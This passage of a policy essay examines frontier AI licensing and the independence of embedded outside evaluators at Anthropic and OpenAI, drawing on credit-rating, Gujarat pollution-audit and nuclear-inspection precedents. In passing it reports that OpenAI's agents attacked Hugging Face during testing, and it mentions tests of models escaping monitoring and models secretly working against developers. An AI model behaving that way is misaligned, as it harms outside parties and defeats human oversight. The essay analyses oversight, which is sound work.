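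California also had a financial reason not to sue OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is some evidence against the idea that dependence on an industry always stops officials from acting against it, although a settlement on easy terms could weaken that evidence.

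### Should frontier models need a licence?

The best argument for licensing is that it would make companies produce evidence before the public bears the risk. CyberScoop reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. California had to ask about these safeguards after an attack, but a licensing regulator could have asked in advance and refused permission until the answer was satisfactory.

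The licence would have to be required before a model is finished, though. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a rule that covered only the sale of finished models would not have prevented the attack. Better precedents are the FDA's power over human trials and the permission a nuclear company needs before it builds a reactor. An AI company would similarly need approval before it trains a very powerful model or tests one in a setting where it might reach the internet. Such a rule would be more intrusive than a licence to sell, and regulators would need considerable expertise to apply it well.

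Critics of licensing doubt that the licensing agency would stay independent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* argues that frontier companies could gain influence over a central regulator without any corruption. It adds that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might also capture the agency, because AI threatens their incomes, and press it to refuse useful products. The public could lose whether AI companies or AI's opponents captured the agency.

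Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition. If an application cost $30 million, it would add about 6% to the estimated $490 million cost of training Grok 4. For a company that spent $10 million on training, the application would cost three times as much as the training. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, much as the FDA waives the fee for a small company's first application. But companies would then lobby over the size of the exemption, as they did over the computing threshold in Europe.

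Open-weight models are a harder case. A company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a cautious regulator might refuse to license its release. That could prevent serious misuse, but it would also deny academics the models they use when frontier companies refuse them access. Licensing could make outside researchers more dependent on the frontier companies, even as officials learned more.

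In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". His earlier position fits Stigler's suspicion that leading companies want barriers to entry. His later one fits the fear of weak rules that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expressed. We can't judge from either statement whether licensing is a good idea, because a company may support a good rule or oppose a bad one for selfish reasons.

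Governments can require companies to provide some evidence without taking on the power to approve every model. The EU's powers and the Illinois audits both do this, and they give companies less opportunity to use an approval process against their rivals. But a company that doesn't have to wait for permission has less reason to provide evidence quickly or fully.

Drugs and nuclear plants need a license, so companies have to produce evidence, and regulators can refuse to grant one. Frontier AI has no such requirement. Companies therefore have no licensing decision to capture, but researchers and officials in the United States have to rely more on what companies choose to reveal. For the independence of AI safety research, that loss probably outweighs the gain. Finance falls in between, because supervisors can examine a bank's records. The closest precedent is oil, where companies worked to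 delay rules and raise the standard of proof.

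## Can outside evaluators stay independent when companies control their access?

No licensing regulator demands evidence from frontier AI companies, so the public depends heavily on the outside evaluators those companies let in. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began taking on some of these as embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access meant to resemble an employee's. They can see far more than academics who study a model from outside. But the company chooses the evaluators, sets their terms and can decline to invite them back, and other industries that chose their own inspectors have a poor record.

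### Who pays for a bond rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy the ratings. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and those companies want high ratings. An agency that is stricter than its competitors may therefore lose customers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares how the two biggest rating agencies rated the same bonds when issuers paid only one of them. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Between those dates, Moody's gave higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The rise was concentrated in bonds that were expected to bring it larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, where leniency was worth most.

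Rating agencies' conflict of interest became worse with mortgage investments. A few investment banks arranged most of the deals, and a bank could show a planned deal to several agencies before deciding which to hire. An agency earned its fee right away, but the investment might not fail for years. That delay weakened the agencies' argument that their reputations kept them honest because nobody would want a rating that investors didn't trust. AI evaluators also have few possible clients, and their mistakes might take just as long to show.

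### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a different arrangement can reduce this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, a court there required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly outside audit. The auditor measured the factory's pollution and reported to the state regulator, but the factory chose and paid the auditor.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 factories, picked at random. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

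1. A lottery decided which auditor went to which factory.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, so the factory could no longer reward or punish anyone.
3. Engineers from independent colleges revisited some of the factories without warning the auditors and measured the same pollutants again. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

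The remaining factories kept hiring their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of the factories broke the limit for soot and dust. The researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose a passing number instead of measuring.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once also reported more honestly under the new ones. The false reports therefore came largely from how factories hired and paid auditors, which replacing dishonest individuals would not have changed.

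The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The researchers made the changes together, so they couldn't separate their effects exactly. The experiment also took place under a regulator that could shut factories down, and honest reports probably led factories to cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on them.

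### Inspectors who live near the reactor

Bak-Coleman writes that embedded evaluation borrows "not so discreetly" from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. These inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which usually stations at least two at each operating site and reassigns them within seven years. The plant's owner pays fees to the commission but can't choose or remove the inspectors.

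Federal rules give a resident inspector the same access as a regular plant employee and require the owner to provide an office. Plant staff are not allowed to warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. If an inspector finds a fault and the owner disagrees, the commission can step up its inspections, impose a fine or order the plant to close. It also publishes most of its inspection reports.

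Resident inspectors can still miss problems. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had them when acid ate most of the way through its reactor's lid.

An embedded AI evaluator may also have an office and a company laptop, but works for an organisation that the company invited and sees only what the agreement between the two allows. An evaluator who objects can tell the company and, depending on the agreement, the public, but no one is obliged to act on the objection.

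Anthropic prefers to compare its evaluators with bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get rotating teams of examiners backed by decades of established practice, while Anthropic has six people from METR. Most nuclear plants have fewer than six inspectors, so the number of evaluators matters less than the lack of an agency behind them.

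### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said within days that they should have "editorial independence". Altman also spoke of "employee-like access".

On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.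 Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture describes this as investment in AI safety, so not all of it is a fee.

Accenture already had other business with Anthropic. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies would form a joint business group to help large organisations adopt its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on them. Accenture could therefore lose consulting work as well as its evaluation fees if it reported that Claude was unsafe.

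On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation groups signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asked that evaluators have full editorial control, payment that doesn't depend on their findings, the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, private conversations with staff, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It also asked that they have no other significant commercial business with the company, a condition Accenture doesn't appear to meet.

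The companies' private position was stricter than their pledges. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have had company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

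Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

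A week later Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details. METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access. It can also object publicly to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

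OpenAI followed on 16 November, the day California sued it. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

The table compares these agreements. A dash marks a point that news coverage left open.

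| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Choice of people | What the company may redact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's Faculty, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unsettled when announced | – | – | New evaluators need Anthropic's approval |
| METR, at Anthropic | METR's donors | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | – | Narrowly defined details; METR may object in public | Anthropic has no veto |
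| SecureBio, at Anthropic | – | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | – | – | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR, at OpenAI | METR's donors | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Confidential information | After redaction |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | – | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI approves the employees Apollo may interview | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports, after redaction |
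| Transluce, at OpenAI | – | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | OpenAI approves the researchers Transluce may consult | Confidential information | After redaction |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | – | Confidential information | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages may mention problems that nobody thought to put in a document.

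Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo can publish what employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Even so, the public might never learn what an employee said about something that left no record.

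OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, thinks all four were good choices and the investigations are valuable but don't fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems fair. No law required OpenAI to open its largest reinforcement learning run to METR, and few outsiders have examined anything comparable.

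### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an outside inquiry depends on what the company allows. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher were to spend two days at OpenAI. The work took six days over three visits, or at most 18 person-days on site.

According to Reuters, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood member of the team, later wrote that the agents' summaries were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

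OpenAI extended the visits and supplied the missing records, and the investigators praised the access they eventually had. None of this shows that OpenAI was trying to hide anything, since a company in crisis may be slow to find its records. But OpenAI decided whether there would be a third visit, whereas a nuclear inspector who found gaps in a plant's records would not have needed another invitation.

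METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions they had described, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that a worry about deterring AI companies from calling in outsiders after future serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

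### The next invitation

Refusing company money doesn't settle whether an evaluator is independent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses but accepts free use of their models, which it needs for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Critics have also questioned its donors' stakes in AI. Even if METR had no such ties and paid for everything itself, it would still need the companies' permission for access.

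Access is valuable to an evaluator, much as rating fees were to Moody's. Without it, an evaluator has less to publish and finds it harder to recruit staff and persuade donors. The company doesn't need to make threats, because it can choose a different evaluator next time, or offer a shorter visit and fewer documents, without giving a reason. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators understand their privileged access "comes at a cost".

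METR and Redwood's caution was also defensible. If one harsh report led every company to handle its next incident privately, the public would know less. Employees who keep quiet to have influence later reason in much the same way. In both cases, the argument for restraint still applies after the first concession, because there is always future access or influence to protect.

Public criticism doesn't always lead a company to restrict an evaluator's access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, and Anthropic gave METR its deepest level of access later the same year. A company that wants the public to believe its evaluators has some reason to tolerate their criticism. But METR's case doesn't show what would happen after a finding that forced Anthropic to delay a major release, which would hurt the company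 far more than an unflattering review.

The terms companies set for evaluators can also improve. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August under stricter terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not say independently what OpenAI had redacted. By November, Apollo had won the right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

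### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to write down what independence requires. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so some of the people the standard covers also wrote it. Self-written rules can still be good, and medical journals also wrote their own disclosure rules.

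Under AEF-1, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares, and answer specific questions about them. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

Bak-Coleman objects that these questions leave large gaps. They don't cover job talks or recent employment, and they don't expressly stop a rival company from controlling the evaluator. He also criticises the standard for ignoring the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields and for letting donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed.

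Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with a hypothetical evaluator who gives his sister his shares in the AI company they founded together, then leaves. Their father, an investor in the company, pays for the evaluation through a charity. During the work, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job, and he worries that a critical report would lose him the job and any further invitations. Bak-Coleman says none of the checklist's specific questions would catch these conflicts. The general duty to disclose conflicts ought to cover at least some of them, but it relies on the evaluator to notice a conflict without being asked about it specifically.

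Bak-Coleman's real example of an evaluator tied to a rival company is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and 19 months later OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its evaluators. If Anthropic still has the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the investment but wouldn't rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

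Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI also discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. A firm might gain from being hard on OpenAI if one of OpenAI's rivals owns shares in it, and from being kind if it might one day want to sell itself to OpenAI. These incentives don't reliably cancel out. By OpenAI's description, Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix faults, which makes the problem less serious. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds like contract work. The simplest remedy would be to call it that and keep the word "independent" for evaluators with fewer ties.

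Evaluators can reasonably reply that they often disclose more than AEF-1 calls for. METR, for example, voluntarily disclosed its team member's job talks with Anthropic. AEF-1 is also one of the few written standards in a new field, and the forum's September letter describes it as a start, with "far more work" remaining. Adding questions to AEF-1 about the past four years of employment, job talks, relatives and donors' holdings would take perhaps half a page.

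Bak-Coleman counts evaluators' need for future access among the standard's failures, but no checklist, however well drafted, can remove that conflict of interest. An evaluator who fully disclosed the conflict would still depend on the company for access.

### Which parts of Gujarat could AI copy?

Central payment would be the easiest of Gujarat's reforms to adopt, because it doesn't require more evaluators. Anthropic already favours pooled funding in the long term. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, started through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. If the Forum could decide which evaluators to pay, they would still have a conflict of interest, but with several companies instead of one. An independent board that the companies couldn't dismiss would be closer to the Gujarat design.

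A lottery would be much harder to run among AI evaluators than among Gujarat's auditors, who could replace one another because they measured the same pollutants by the same methods. AI evaluators specialise. Apollo looks for models that secretly work against their developers, while SecureBio knows about biological weapons, and neither could easily do the other's job. There may be only two or three suitable teams for a given question, and one of them may be busy or have a conflict of interest. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If evaluators could not work at two companies at once, a restriction the companies have discussed, even fewer teams would be available.

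Evaluators could instead choose what they examine at random. OpenAI now approves the employees whom Apollo may interview. Apollo could draw names at random from a list of everyone who worked on a model, and do the same with training runs, days of monitoring records or incident reports. The company would then struggle to steer evaluators towards its most favourable work. Random selection would require no extra evaluators, and the company could still withhold particular secrets if it stated its reasons.

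Back-checks need a second team, but not a large one. Suppose that each of an evaluator's tests has a one in five chance of being repeated by someone else, and that the evaluator has softened five results. The chance that the second team repeats at least one of those five is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A government institute or a rival evaluator could repeat another evaluator's tests part-time. This would work for tests that two teams can run in the same way, such as tests of whether an AI agent can escape its monitoring. The company would have to keep the same version of the model available and give both teams access to it.

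Paying evaluators for accuracy suits AI least well, because it requires a true answer to check theirs against. In Gujarat, engineers could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. Nobody can do that for METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, which METR itself considered to have a wide margin of error. Without a true answer, bonuses for agreeing with a second team would reward evaluators for guessing what others will say.

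All of these reforms depend on the inspection taking place. Gujarat's factories had to be audited, so they could not avoid a stricter auditor by skipping the audit. The audits that Illinois will require are a step in that direction. The voluntary White House Accord also promises outside evaluation, but it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Until audits are compulsory, central payment and back-checks could make evaluators more honest at companies willing to be audited, but could also make some companies less willing.

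Embedded AI evaluators are in a much weaker position than resident nuclear inspectors, who answer to an agency that the plant's owner can't turn away. The closest precedent is credit-rating agencies, which also depended on a few powerful customers for their next job. METR takes no fee, so it is better off than those agencies in one way, but Accenture has much the same conflict they had. Many bond issuers, though, could hardly sell their bonds without a rating, so they could at most look for a lenient agency. In most of the United States, an AI company can still sell its models without any outside evaluator, so it has more power over evaluators than bond issuers had over the agencies.
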